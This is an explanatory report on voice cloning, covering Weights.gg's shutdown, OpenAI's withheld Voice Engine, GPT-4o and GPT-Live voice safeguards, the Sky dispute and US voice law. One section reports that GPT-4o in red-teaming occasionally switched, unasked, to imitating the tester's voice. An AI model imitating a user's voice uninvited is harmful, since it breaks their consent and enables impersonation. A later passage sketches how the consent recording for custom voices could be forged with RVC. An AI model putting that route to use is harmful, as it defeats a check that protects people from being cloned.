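Weights.gg announced in March 2026 that it would shut down. A petition dated 24 March mentions the closure, so users had at least a week's warning. AudioCleaner AI's paraphrase says that services would go offline after 31 March, while Techstrong AI cites a notice on the company's website that dates the end of all services and content to 1 April. Both describe the same moment. AudioCleaner AI was probably paraphrasing the advance warning, and the notice was probably the message that visitors found after the closure.

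AudioCleaner AI gives the fullest account of the company's reasons for closing. Besides the lack of profit and the cost of dealing with abuse and spam, it says the team tried several ways of earning money, none of which covered the running costs.

As a competitor, AudioCleaner AI had a reason to prefer a financial explanation. Its own library offers imitations of Taylor Swift, Kendrick Lamar and SpongeBob, so citing legal danger would have been awkward in an advertisement for the same kind of product. But it was writing for Weights.gg users, many of whom would have seen the notice and could have spotted an invented reason. A financial explanation also fits a service that gave away so much of what it was trying to sell.

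AI Directory instead attributes the closure to legal and copyright risk, but gives no indication that the company ever cited this reason. The same article also blames the difficulty of moderating uploads at scale.

The two explanations overlap because both include the burden of policing uploads, which complaints from singers or record labels would have increased. A startup that could not pay for enough moderation probably could not have paid for a long lawsuit either. It would also have had little reason to discuss its legal exposure in a farewell to users, especially if it was negotiating a sale. Legal risk may therefore have contributed to the decision to close, even if the notice did not mention it. Still, lack of profit has better support as the main reason, because it comes from an account of the company's own statement.

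Neither explanation mentions OpenAI. If the two companies had already agreed on a deal in March, the stated reasons could all be true but omit the most immediate reason for closing, which would be the deal itself.

The site had let people download voice models since at least October 2023, so users who believed the notice could download models before the deadline and load the files into another RVC program. Models trained in Replay were already on the user's own computer, and an installed copy of Replay should have kept working with them unless the app depended on the company's servers. The chat characters were probably the hardest to keep, because their memories of past conversations were part of an online service.

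It is unclear whether the company offered a way to export a whole account at once. Without one, a prolific uploader would have had to save each model separately. Anyone who suspected an April Fools' joke and waited until 1 April to find out was too late to save their models. The petition for a backup site collected 21 signatures out of a target of 1,000.

Voxelcraft, who had told users that the old models were safe on Weights.gg, had at least posted them in two other communities as well.

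## How Voice Engine works and why OpenAI withheld it

OpenAI already had a voice cloner when hobbyists began sharing RVC models in 2023. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, the blog post that introduced Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, dates its development to late 2022. ChatGPT had used the model since September 2023, but only with a few voices that OpenAI had chosen. Only OpenAI and a small group of partners could use it to clone new voices.

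### From a short sample to new speech

OpenAI's follow-up post, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), outlines how Voice Engine turns text and a 15-second sample into speech.

OpenAI first trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts. The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make for a given text, and how these vary with voice, accent and speaking style. Many Americans pronounce the "t" in "water" almost like a "d", while some Londoners drop it. A model trained on enough speakers of both kinds can predict from a short sample how a new speaker would probably say the word, even if the sample does not contain it.

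To produce speech, Voice Engine uses diffusion, which means that it starts with random noise and gradually removes the noise until speech is left. Diffusion models generally learn this from real recordings to which their developers have added noise:

x = √a·s + √(1−a)·ε

Here s is the clean recording, ε is random noise, x is the mixture, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the recording remains in the mixture. If a is 0.81, the mixture contains the recording at 0.9 of its strength and the noise at about 0.44. If a is 0, the mixture is only noise. The network learns to estimate the noise from many such mixtures. It can then start from pure noise, subtract part of its estimate, and repeat. In Voice Engine, the text and the sample guide this process.

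The formula is the textbook version because OpenAI has not published its own equations. The two posts describe the model as small but do not give its size or the source of its training recordings.

OpenAI does not adjust the model for each speaker. *A Voice Cloning Method Based on the Improved HiFi-GAN Model* describes two older approaches that require training for each voice. Developers can train a whole system on a large collection of one person's speech, which is tedious to gather, or they can fine-tune an existing model on a smaller sample. Fine-tuning, which RVC also relies on, needs less audio but raises the cost of storing and running the voices.

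| | RVC | Voice Engine |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | a recording of speech or singing | text |
| Audio of the imitated person | ideally 10 to 50 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Training for each voice | yes | no |
| Where the voice is stored | in a parameter file, often with an index file | in the sample |
| Where timing and emphasis come from | the user's recording | the model |
| Who can run it | anyone with the files | OpenAI and approved partners |

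Voice Engine uses the same parameters for every voice it imitates, so it doesn't create a separate model of each voice that fans could download and share. It would also have been of little use for AI covers, because it takes no melody as input and OpenAI's posts describe only speech.

The sample affects the accent as well as the tone of the voice. OpenAI reports that if the sample comes from a French speaker and the text is in English, the result is English with a French accent. In an RVC conversion, much of the accent comes from the speaker in the source recording.

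The short sample also puts more people at risk. Most people have never published the ten minutes of clean audio that RVC needs. A tool like Voice Engine can imitate almost anyone because it needs only fifteen seconds, which a holiday video or voicemail greeting can provide.

### The partners and their terms

OpenAI began testing Voice Engine privately with outside partners in late 2023. By the end of March 2024, about ten developers had access, according to The Japan Times (2024). OpenAI named five organisations:

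- Age of Learning, an education company, used it for scripted voice-overs and, together with the language model GPT-4, for spoken replies to pupils.
- HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, used it to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice.
- Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers, used it to give them spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.
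- Livox, a communication app for people with disabilities, used it to offer people who cannot speak a less robotic voice that stays the same across languages.
- Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, used it to recreate the voices of patients who had lost theirs.

Only HeyGen and Lifespan clearly needed to copy a particular person's voice. The other three mainly wanted a wider choice of natural voices, which OpenAI could also have provided by hiring more actors.

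The Lifespan pilot produced the best-known case. Alexis Bogan lost most of her speech in 2023, at about 20, after surgeons removed a tumour near her brain stem. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease* that her doctors found a school video in which she explained how to make a pasta salad. They used only 15 seconds of it, partly because cooking noises spoiled other parts and partly to test whether such a short clip would be enough for future patients, who might have only a voicemail.

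It was enough, though the voice occasionally mispronounced a word or had flat intonation. Bogan got a phone app that only she can use, and soon she was typing sentences into it about 40 times a day. When she typed "ha ha ha ha" for the children at the preschool where she worked, it sounded like her old laugh.

All the partners had to agree to OpenAI's terms. They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, and they needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent. They also had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.

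Another rule barred partners from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. HeyGen, for instance, could clone the voice of the presenter in a client's video with the presenter's permission, but could not offer the public a page for uploading samples like the one at the core of Weights.gg.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio with a signal meant to let it trace clips back to Voice Engine. It monitored how partners used the model, which was possible because they depended on its service. The watermark cannot help anyone identify a clone made with other software, and the posts do not explain whether it survives a phone line or a re-recording. They also do not explain how OpenAI checked that a speaker had agreed, so the company may have largely trusted about ten known organisations to follow the consent rule.

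OpenAI seems to have been less strict in its own tests. It tested the early prototype on "a mix of public and private voice samples" and did not mention in its account whether those speakers had consented. It did say that it kept the resulting audio for internal testing and did not train its products on it.

### What OpenAI wanted before a wider release

OpenAI said it withheld the model because of the risk of misuse, which it called "especially top of mind in an election year". Thousands of New Hampshire voters had already received calls in January 2024 in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) reported that the authorities were still investigating the calls when OpenAI made its announcement.

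OpenAI proposed two safeguards for any broad release of voice cloning, by itself or others. Voice authentication would check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. A "no-go voice list" would detect and block attempts to create a voice too similar to a prominent person's.

The list would have stopped a fake Biden, but it would not protect people who are not famous. O'Brien mentions a Maryland case in which the authorities charged a high school's athletic director with faking a recording of the principal making racist remarks. A list of prominent voices would not include a school principal, but authentication would have protected the principal if the software could tell a live speaker from a recording.

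A no-go list also needs a threshold for "too similar", and OpenAI did not propose one. A threshold that is too strict would stop people who happen to sound like a film star from cloning their own voices, while one that is too loose would let users clone a recognisable imitation by slightly altering the sample.

OpenAI also asked for four changes that it could not make alone:

- Banks and other institutions should stop using voices to verify customers. A system that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity may also accept a good clone of it.
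- Policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices from misuse in AI.
- The public should learn what AI can do, including that a convincing recording may be fake.
- Developers should speed up work on tracing the origin of audio and video, so that people know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI.

OpenAI had been privately demonstrating the prototype to senior policymakers in several countries since the summer of 2023 and discussing the risks with them. It wrote that people should understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not", so the announcement was partly a warning about what others would build.

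### A postponed launch

Earlier in March 2024, OpenAI told reporters at a briefing that it would offer the tool to as many as 100 developers, who would have to apply. A spokesperson later said the company had scaled back the plan after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives, The Japan Times reported.

In March 2025, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that Voice Engine was still unreleased and gave more details of OpenAI's plan. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) relays the main points. OpenAI had planned to launch the tool on 7 March 2024 as Custom Voices. It meant to choose developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in "innovative and responsible" ways.

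OpenAI had set prices for Voice Engine. BGR reported them as $15 per million tokens for standard voices and $30 for high-quality ones, but the unit was probably characters, which OpenAI also used to price its preset voices. A million characters is about 18 hours of speech, so a cloned voice would have cost less than a dollar an hour at the standard rate.

On 19 March, twelve days after the missed launch date, OpenAI filed a trademark application for Voice Engine. Fortune took this as a sign that OpenAI wanted to compete with voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The filing shows that the company saw a business in voice, but gives little indication of whether it still intended to sell voice cloning.

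The election only partly explains this sequence. When OpenAI chose the March date, it knew that 2024 was an election year, and the New Hampshire calls had already happened. The feedback better explains the sudden change of plan, though it may well have been about the election. OpenAI still did not release Voice Engine after the November 2024 vote. It told TechCrunch that it was still learning from its partners, who were now using the tool for customer support and video game characters as well as speech therapy.

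Voice Engine was becoming outdated by then. In May 2024, less than two months after unveiling it, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that produces speech directly. The programmer Willison (2024) pointed out that the voice in that demonstration did not come from Voice Engine, and OpenAI acknowledged in June that GPT-4o made possible interactions that the older model could not offer. Having a better voice model gave OpenAI less reason to launch Voice Engine, regardless of its views on safety.

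OpenAI does not appear to have made Voice Engine generally available by December 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says developers can ask the company's sales staff about a custom voice for a newer model, but it does not mention Voice Engine.

OpenAI also appears to be retiring the products it built on Voice Engine. It will shut down tts-1 and tts-1-hd on 6 January 2027. These are probably the text-to-speech models it launched in November 2023, whose preset voices Voice Engine copied from 15-second samples of professional actors. ChatGPT's "Standard" voice, most likely the successor to the 2023 voice mode, will be retired on 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's help page. If both identifications are right, Voice Engine will have no known public use after early January 2027.

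Some people will miss the voices that OpenAI is retiring. In *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, Snell (2026) describes choosing one of OpenAI's least advanced voices for an audio newsletter because it was among the few modern ones that never left out, changed or invented words. Listen Later, an app that reads saved articles aloud and has many visually impaired users, also relies on one of the retiring voices.

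### Was OpenAI right to withhold it?

Within days of the decision, Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford University and a former White House official for cybersecurity policy, said OpenAI was right to wait "until more guardrails against abuse are in place" (Wright, 2024, *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*).

Chris Smith, a writer at BGR, went further and argued that ordinary people should not have the tool at all for now. Smith worried about criminals and political fakes, but also about people who clone a friend's voice for fun and make it say something awful. Smith cited the deepfakes users made when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a better image generator in 2025 as a precedent. Smith accepted that dubbing, live translation and helping patients were good uses, but hoped OpenAI would release the tool only once the public could recognise cloned audio or AI companies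 could label it clearly.

The first of Smith's conditions may never be met. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* tested whether listeners could tell clones of 220 speakers' voices from the originals, and found that they do this poorly. Cloning software is likely to improve faster than people's ability to detect clones, so labelling is the more realistic hope.

The same study also illustrates the main objection to withholding. The researchers made all their clones with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, one of OpenAI's competitors. Several startups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, so a fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could go elsewhere. (Wright's article hides this problem by claiming that ElevenLabs' software could not recreate a real person's voice. That was wrong. O'Brien reported a few weeks later that ElevenLabs had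 tested cloning for people with speech loss, including a lawyer who used a clone in court.)

Smith anticipated this objection. People had already used other companies' tools for scams and fake celebrities, but Smith thought a cheap and easy version from OpenAI would make such abuse easier. That is a good argument against putting a cloning button in ChatGPT, with its enormous audience, but a weaker one against OpenAI's actual plan to give access to 100 developers it chose, because a scammer would have found it simpler to open an account with a competitor.

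Mirza (2024), writing with several co-authors in *AI Grand Rounds*, argued that suppressing voice cloning "may inflict tangible harm on patients" by denying them the chance to get their voices back. Earlier personalised systems required patients to record a lot of speech in advance, which is impossible for someone who loses their voice suddenly, as Bogan did. Mirza was one of the doctors who ran the Lifespan pilot, and so had first-hand knowledge of the benefit as well as an interest in seeing the project grow.

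Jeff Harris, who led the product at OpenAI, largely conceded the point. He told O'Brien that the company wanted everyone whose voice it used to be "consenting on an ongoing basis", and that the next step was an authentication tool that would let users copy only their own voices. But this might shut out a patient like Bogan, who could no longer speak clearly enough to pass the check. For such patients, Harris proposed giving trusted medical providers freer access.

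The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Mirza's article calls for progress that is swift "yet responsible", which is compatible with keeping the tool from the general public, and Harris accepted that hospitals needed an exception. They still disagreed about how quickly OpenAI should extend it. By May 2024, Bogan's doctors had begun cloning the voices of other patients in Rhode Island and hoped to reach hospitals around the world, but OpenAI has not published how many patients eventually got access.

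Doctors can now clone patients' voices without waiting for OpenAI, at least when they can plan ahead. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* describes a study in which clinicians recorded patients for 30 to 60 seconds before major tongue surgery. They cloned the voices with IndicF5, a free text-to-speech model, on an offline computer without a graphics card, so no recording left the hospital's systems. This should also work with an old video if the sound is clean enough.

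The stronger the objection about rivals is, the weaker the objection about patients becomes. If other cloners were as good as Voice Engine, OpenAI's caution prevented little abuse, but patients could use those cloners instead. If Voice Engine was much better, withholding it deprived patients of more but also prevented more fraud. Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, told Wright that the model was "a tangible uptick" on the state of the art, which suggests a real but modest lead in 2024. If so, withholding it from the public did a little good and less harm than the objection about patients implies, and the stronger complaint is that hospitals needed OpenAI's invitation to use it.

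### Consent first, or an open catalogue

OpenAI's rules require a speaker's permission before anyone clones their voice, so a singer who does nothing is protected as long as the partners comply. On Weights.gg, a fan could publish a voice model without permission, and a singer who objected would have had to find it and ask for its removal, perhaps again for every new upload.

A no-go list would also have blocked many of the voices that made Weights.gg famous. Bugs Bunny is a harder case because OpenAI's terms require the consent of the "original speaker", who would be a voice actor, and several actors have played the part.

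The two approaches also differ when someone changes their mind. Ongoing consent, as Harris described it, means a speaker can withdraw, and OpenAI can then stop generating speech from the sample. Clips already saved will remain, but nobody can use the service to make more. A singer who approved a downloadable voice model cannot stop people who have downloaded it from making new clips.

One advantage of the open catalogue for people like Bogan was that they didn't need a doctor or an invitation from OpenAI to use it. A patient with ten minutes of clean recordings from before their illness could have trained a model on Weights.gg and typed sentences for it to speak.

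## How OpenAI limits the voices in its released products

OpenAI did not release Voice Engine to the public, but in 2024 it released GPT-4o, which could also imitate voices. The model takes in speech and answers aloud, and in testing it occasionally replied to people in a voice like their own. OpenAI responded by restricting the model to a few approved voices and cutting it off when it used any other.

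### Why a speech model can copy the person talking to it

ChatGPT's original voice mode could not imitate a user's voice, because the model that produced its speech received only text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the mode used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply, and a third to read the reply aloud.

GPT-4o uses one neural network to process the speech it receives and generate its spoken replies, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model. It predicts each piece of its output from everything that came before, including the user's voice in a spoken conversation. Voices in recordings rarely change mid-sentence, so a model trained on many recordings probably learns to continue in the voice it has just received.

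The model also needs this ability for its normal voice. OpenAI trained it to reply in the voice of a sample placed in the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. This is much like zero-shot cloning, except that OpenAI picks the sample. The company probably could not have removed the ability without losing the approved voices too.

More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for faults in GPT-4o from March to June 2024. In one recording that OpenAI published, the model suddenly shouts "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's, though nobody had asked it to imitate them.

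OpenAI says such cases are rare and links some of them to very short, often inaudible messages, which people send when they cough or talk to ChatGPT in a noisy car. It does not explain the link, but perhaps the model couldn't detect where the user's turn ended and predicted more of the user's speech instead of a reply.

### Approved voices and the classifier

OpenAI made the approved voices with voice actors and trained GPT-4o on examples of replies in those voices. This training makes other voices unlikely but does not rule them out, so OpenAI added a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the chosen voice.

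OpenAI published two measures of how well this works. Precision is the share of the classifier's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of wrong voices that it caught:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all cases of a wrong voice

The classifier had a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, with a recall of 1.0 in both. Suppose the model switches to a wrong voice in 48 test conversations, and the classifier stops all 48, plus two others by mistake. Recall is 48/48 = 1.0 and precision is 48/50 = 0.96, as in the English results. If the classifier had caught only 36 of the 48, recall would have been 36/48 = 0.75, and 12 people would have heard the wrong voice.

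Precision depends heavily on how common wrong voices are in the test, which OpenAI does not disclose. They are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If one conversation in 10,000 had a wrong voice, the classifier would correctly stop 100 in a million. If it also stopped good conversations at the rate in the example (2 in 952), it would wrongly stop about 2,100, and its precision would be below 5%.

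OpenAI does not give the number of test samples either. If there were 300 wrong voices and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. OpenAI also claims to catch 100% only of "meaningful deviations" from the approved voice, and does not define "meaningful". The results are good evidence that the classifier catches obvious switches, but they cannot show that it catches every imitation.

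The system's main known drawback is that it interrupts some conversations unnecessarily. OpenAI acknowledged that the system ended too many conversations in languages other than English, although the precision figures for English and non-English conversations are almost the same.

For copyright reasons, OpenAI also built filters to block music in GPT-4o's output, and it instructed the model not to sing at all during an early trial of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. These restrictions ruled out AI covers, even in an approved voice.

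### The Sky dispute

The classifier can detect whether ChatGPT is using an approved voice, but not whether that voice sounds like somebody else. This became a problem in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o and many listeners thought that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*.

Johansson said in a statement that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered to hire her as a voice for ChatGPT in September 2023. She declined, and Altman asked again two days before the demonstration. She found Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice, as quoted in TechRadar's *The ChatGPT ‘Sky’ assistant wasn't a deliberate copy of Scarlett Johansson’s voice*, and said that friends and family had noticed the likeness. Her lawyers asked OpenAI to explain exactly how it had made the voice.

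OpenAI announced on 19 May that it was pausing Sky, shortly before Johansson released her statement. Altman apologised the next day for not communicating better, but denied that OpenAI had meant Sky to resemble her. In OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), he said the company had cast Sky's actor before it approached Johansson. More than 400 actors had applied in 2023, according to the technology site Neowin, and OpenAI had chosen five.

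The Washington Post examined documents and recordings and interviewed people involved in the casting. Its report, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, largely supports OpenAI. In brief recordings of the actor's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent, who asked not to be named, said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film *Her* to the actor. In a statement quoted by the technology writer Siegler, the actor said people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

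The recordings make it very unlikely that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice, and Sky had been in ChatGPT since September 2023, months before the demonstration. The evidence about OpenAI's motives is weaker. OpenAI supplied some of the documents, and the agent could only know what the company had told her client. Somebody at OpenAI may have liked the resemblance without telling the actor. Altman's offers show that he wanted Johansson's voice, but he could have wanted it in addition to the five voices OpenAI already had.

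If OpenAI's account is right, it cloned no one's voice without permission, but many people still thought Sky sounded like a famous actor who had refused the job. A consent check would not have prevented this, because the person whose voice OpenAI used had agreed. The classifier would also have allowed Sky, which was on the approved list.

OpenAI's stated principle was that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice" (Fortune, 2024). This wording allows accidental resemblance, but OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice anyway. The decision was considerate towards Johansson but hard on the actor who voiced Sky, who lost her place in the product because her natural voice was considered too similar to Johansson's.

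### Rules for users, and the lesson of Sora

OpenAI also restricts what customers may do with its models. A November 2025 version of its *Usage policies* prohibits using OpenAI's services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". A separate clause restricts the use of a person's voice or photorealistic image without their consent.

OpenAI's rules did not stop users of Sora, its video app, from making deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. After Cranston complained, he and OpenAI issued a joint statement in October 2025 with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that Sora would no longer let users make videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices.

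Unlike Voice Engine, Sora was already in use when OpenAI tightened its safeguards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* summarises later controls that let people who create a digital character of themselves decide who may use its appearance and voice, and withdraw that access. Users who upload images of other people have to confirm that they have consent, so OpenAI still relies on users to be honest about this.

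OpenAI's *Service terms*, which the company updated in November 2026, also prohibit users from using audio of ChatGPT's voices commercially or distributing it as a standalone recording. Weights.gg, by contrast, encouraged users to post their covers on TikTok.

### What changed with the 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a speech model for developers, on 7 May 2026, eight days before the Times reported the purchase of Weights.gg. Developers use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets them build the company's models into other products. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes classifiers that can halt a conversation if it breaks the rules on harmful content. Developers also have to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. The announcement includes scores for reasoning and following instructions, but none for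 voice imitation.

GPT-Live-1 followed on 8 July and became ChatGPT's default voice model for paying users. It can listen and speak at the same time, whereas Advanced Voice Mode had to wait for the user to finish. This might remove one trigger for accidental imitation, since the model no longer depends on cleanly separated turns, but it may also be receiving the user's voice while producing its own.

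At launch, GPT-Live had nine predefined voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it had safeguards against imitating real people. The company did not describe these safeguards, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's classifier is still in use.

The test results are also less informative than those for GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers tried to make the model impersonate people with all the outer safeguards off. OpenAI lists voice cloning among the areas that were "policy-compliant by default", which apparently means the model behaved acceptably before anyone worked on the problem. This is encouraging because the GPT-4o results depended on a second program to catch the model's mistakes. But OpenAI does not report how many attempts the testers made, what methods they used or whether any succeeded.

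The scores OpenAI published for GPT-Live-1 cover risks other than voice imitation, including illicit behaviour, self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance. On difficult prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from real conversations, the model scored 0.97, compared with 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode. For voice cloning, OpenAI has published figures for the 2024 generation but only a short description for the 2026 one.

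On 31 July, OpenAI began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google, to supported GPT-Live audio. The public can upload a file to a verification tool that checks for the watermark. The watermark can help a journalist establish that a suspicious clip came from OpenAI but, like Voice Engine's, it doesn't help with clones made by other software.

### Custom voices

OpenAI now lets developers create their own voices, with restrictions. It announced in March 2025 that it was exploring ways to do this. Its *Changelog* lists the launch of custom voices, which copy a recorded speaker, for "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025. It also lists the launch of prompt-to-voice, which makes a voice from a written description, for all API customers on 16 October 2026.

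| | From a recording | From a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create one | customers OpenAI approves | all API customers |
| What they provide | a consent recording and a voice sample | text |
| Maximum per organisation | 20 | 100 |
| Where it works | GPT-Live and several other speech services | GPT-Live only |
| Consent recording | required | not required |

OpenAI does not publish its eligibility criteria and refers interested customers to its sales staff. It probably favours businesses with large contracts. A hobbyist who used Weights.gg would have little chance of qualifying.

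OpenAI sets out the procedure for copying a speaker in its developer documentation:

1. The speaker reads out a set phrase, claiming ownership of the voice and agreeing that OpenAI may make a synthetic model of it. The phrase is available in 16 languages, and any departure from the script makes the upload fail.
2. The developer uploads the recording and receives an ID for the consent.
3. The developer uploads a sample of the same person speaking, no longer than 60 seconds, together with that ID. For GPT-Live, the sample needs at least five seconds of actual speech.
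4. The system rejects the sample if the speaker does not match the consent recording. Otherwise, it creates the voice and returns another ID, which the developer uses to select the voice in later conversations.

This is close to the voice authentication OpenAI proposed in 2024, and it should stop most attempts to clone a celebrity's voice. The developer gets only an ID for the voice, so OpenAI can disable it later.

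The consent recording could be forged because everyone reads the same public phrase. Somebody could record the phrase, convert the recording to Taylor Swift's voice with RVC, and submit it with a genuine sample of Swift, and the two might well match. OpenAI's documentation does not mention a test for synthetic speech or for whether the speaker is present. But anyone who can forge the consent already has a working clone and little reason to go through OpenAI's sales department for another. Requiring OpenAI to approve customers may therefore prevent more abuse than the recording does.

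The documentation does not describe an exception for patients who can no longer read the phrase aloud, although Jeff Harris of OpenAI proposed one in 2024.

Prompt-to-voice raises the same problem as Sky. Developers can describe qualities such as accent, age, pitch and raspiness, and OpenAI advises them to change one at a time until they like the result. It tells them not to ask for a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, but somebody could describe a celebrity's voice without using the name and keep adjusting it. Most attempts would probably produce only a vague likeness, because a few adjectives describe a particular person's voice only crudely. That may still be enough to make listeners think of the celebrity if the script also suggests who is meant to be speaking.

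OpenAI's terms prohibit using the tool to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and the necessary rights, and require customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. OpenAI does not say in its documentation whether software compares new voices with those of famous people. It also excludes prompt-to-voice from its promise to cover certain legal claims against customers, so a developer whose invented voice sounds too much like a real actor cannot count on that protection.

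These rules matter more now that GPT-Live can make phone calls. OpenAI says that since 2 November 2026, any organisation using the API has been able to connect it to a telephone service to call people. The person who answers cannot see a label on a screen, so the caller has to say aloud that the voice is AI.

### Is any of this from Weights.gg?

There is no public evidence that any released OpenAI product uses Weights.gg's technology, or that the startup's former staff worked on one. Custom voices made from recordings came out in December 2025, and the Times's sources placed the purchase in 2026. GPT-Realtime-2 may have come out too soon after the purchase for a handful of new employees to make much difference, but the date of the deal is unknown.

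GPT-Live and prompt-to-voice are more plausible candidates because they came later. Weights.gg does not appear in OpenAI's changelog up to 5 November 2026, but changelogs rarely credit acquired companies. The GPT-4o report listed individual contributors, but the GPT-Live announcement lists only OpenAI as its author, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone from Weights.gg was on the team.

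## What the law says about a catalogue of imitated voices

Suppose a fan trains a voice model on four Taylor Swift songs and uploads it to Weights.gg under Swift's name and picture, and other users download it to make AI covers. Swift could object to the imitation and the owners of the songs to the copying, but they would rely on different US laws and might have to sue different people. Nobody appears to have sued Weights.gg over a model like this.

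### Copying the songs

The fan has to copy the songs to train on them, and copyright gives the owner of a recording control over copies. The owner is usually a record company, though Swift bought back her early albums in 2025. The fan's best defence would be fair use, an exception to copyright. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

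*Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions two California rulings from June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that found training AI on books to be fair use. A fan who copies one singer's work to produce more singing in the same voice has a weaker defence, because the results may compete with the singer's own recordings. The judge in the Anthropic case refused to excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated books, which is a bad sign for anyone who trained a model on ripped songs.

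If the fair use defense failed, the owner of recordings registered in time could claim $750 to $30,000 per recording, or up to $150,000 if the fan knew the copying was illegal. For four songs, the total could range from $3,000 to $600,000.

Sharing the finished model is harder to challenge under copyright law. The Copyright Act treats an object as a copy of a recording if the sounds can be reproduced from it, with a machine if necessary, and nobody can play "Shake It Off" from an RVC parameter file. The index file is closer to a copy because its contents come directly from the songs, but it doesn't include the melody.

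Weights.gg users could also paste a YouTube link and have the company's servers train a model, so the company would have had difficulty arguing that only its users had copied anything. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects sites that store files for users, provided they remove infringing files on request and cut off repeat offenders. Fetching a song from YouTube and training a model on it may go beyond storage.

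The covers raise a different copyright problem, and the claim usually belongs to someone other than the imitated singer. If someone puts Swift's voice on a Johnny Cash song, the cover reuses Cash's backing track and the song's melody and lyrics. The owners of those can object, but Swift has no copyright in any of them.

### The voice itself

In 1988, a federal appeals court wrote that "a voice is not copyrightable" in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, the best-known American case about an imitated singer. Ford's advertising agency had wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her manager declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Many people who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing.

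The agency had a licence for the song, so Midler could not object to its use. A California statute on the commercial use of people's voices did not help her either, because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. But the court held that she could sue under California's common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Under its ruling, a company commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

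A *Midler* claim is a form of the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity and differs from state to state. Swift's voice is easily famous enough for such a claim, and a model with her name on it is a deliberate imitation. The claim also requires that the imitation be used to sell something, which is harder to show. A fan who gives the model away may not be selling anything, but Weights.gg sold subscriptions and in-app purchases.

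*Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case, deals more closely with voice cloning. According to Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, people using pseudonyms approached the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and promised that the recordings were only for academic or internal purposes. These people were employees or founders of Lovo, a text-to-speech company. The actors later found that Lovo was offering subscribers clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

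Lovo asked the judge, J. Paul Oetken, to dismiss the case. On 10 July 2025 he dismissed some claims and let others continue.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Lovo broke its agreements with the actors | continued |
| Lovo used one of Sage's actual recordings in its marketing, infringing copyright | continued |
| Lovo infringed copyright by training on the recordings | dismissed, but the actors could add detail and try again |
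| The clones' speech infringes copyright in the recordings | dismissed |
| Lovo broke federal trademark law | dismissed |
| Lovo violated New York's right of publicity | continued |
| Lovo misled its customers, contrary to New York consumer law | continued |

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the surviving claims were not findings against Lovo.

Copyright in a recording does not cover a new recording that only imitates it. Oetken wrote that copyright "does not extend to this kind of imperfect mimicry", however advanced the technology. That reasoning also defeated the claim that Lovo was responsible for copyright infringement by customers who used the clones. It would also protect the fan's Swift model from a claim that its singing infringes her records.

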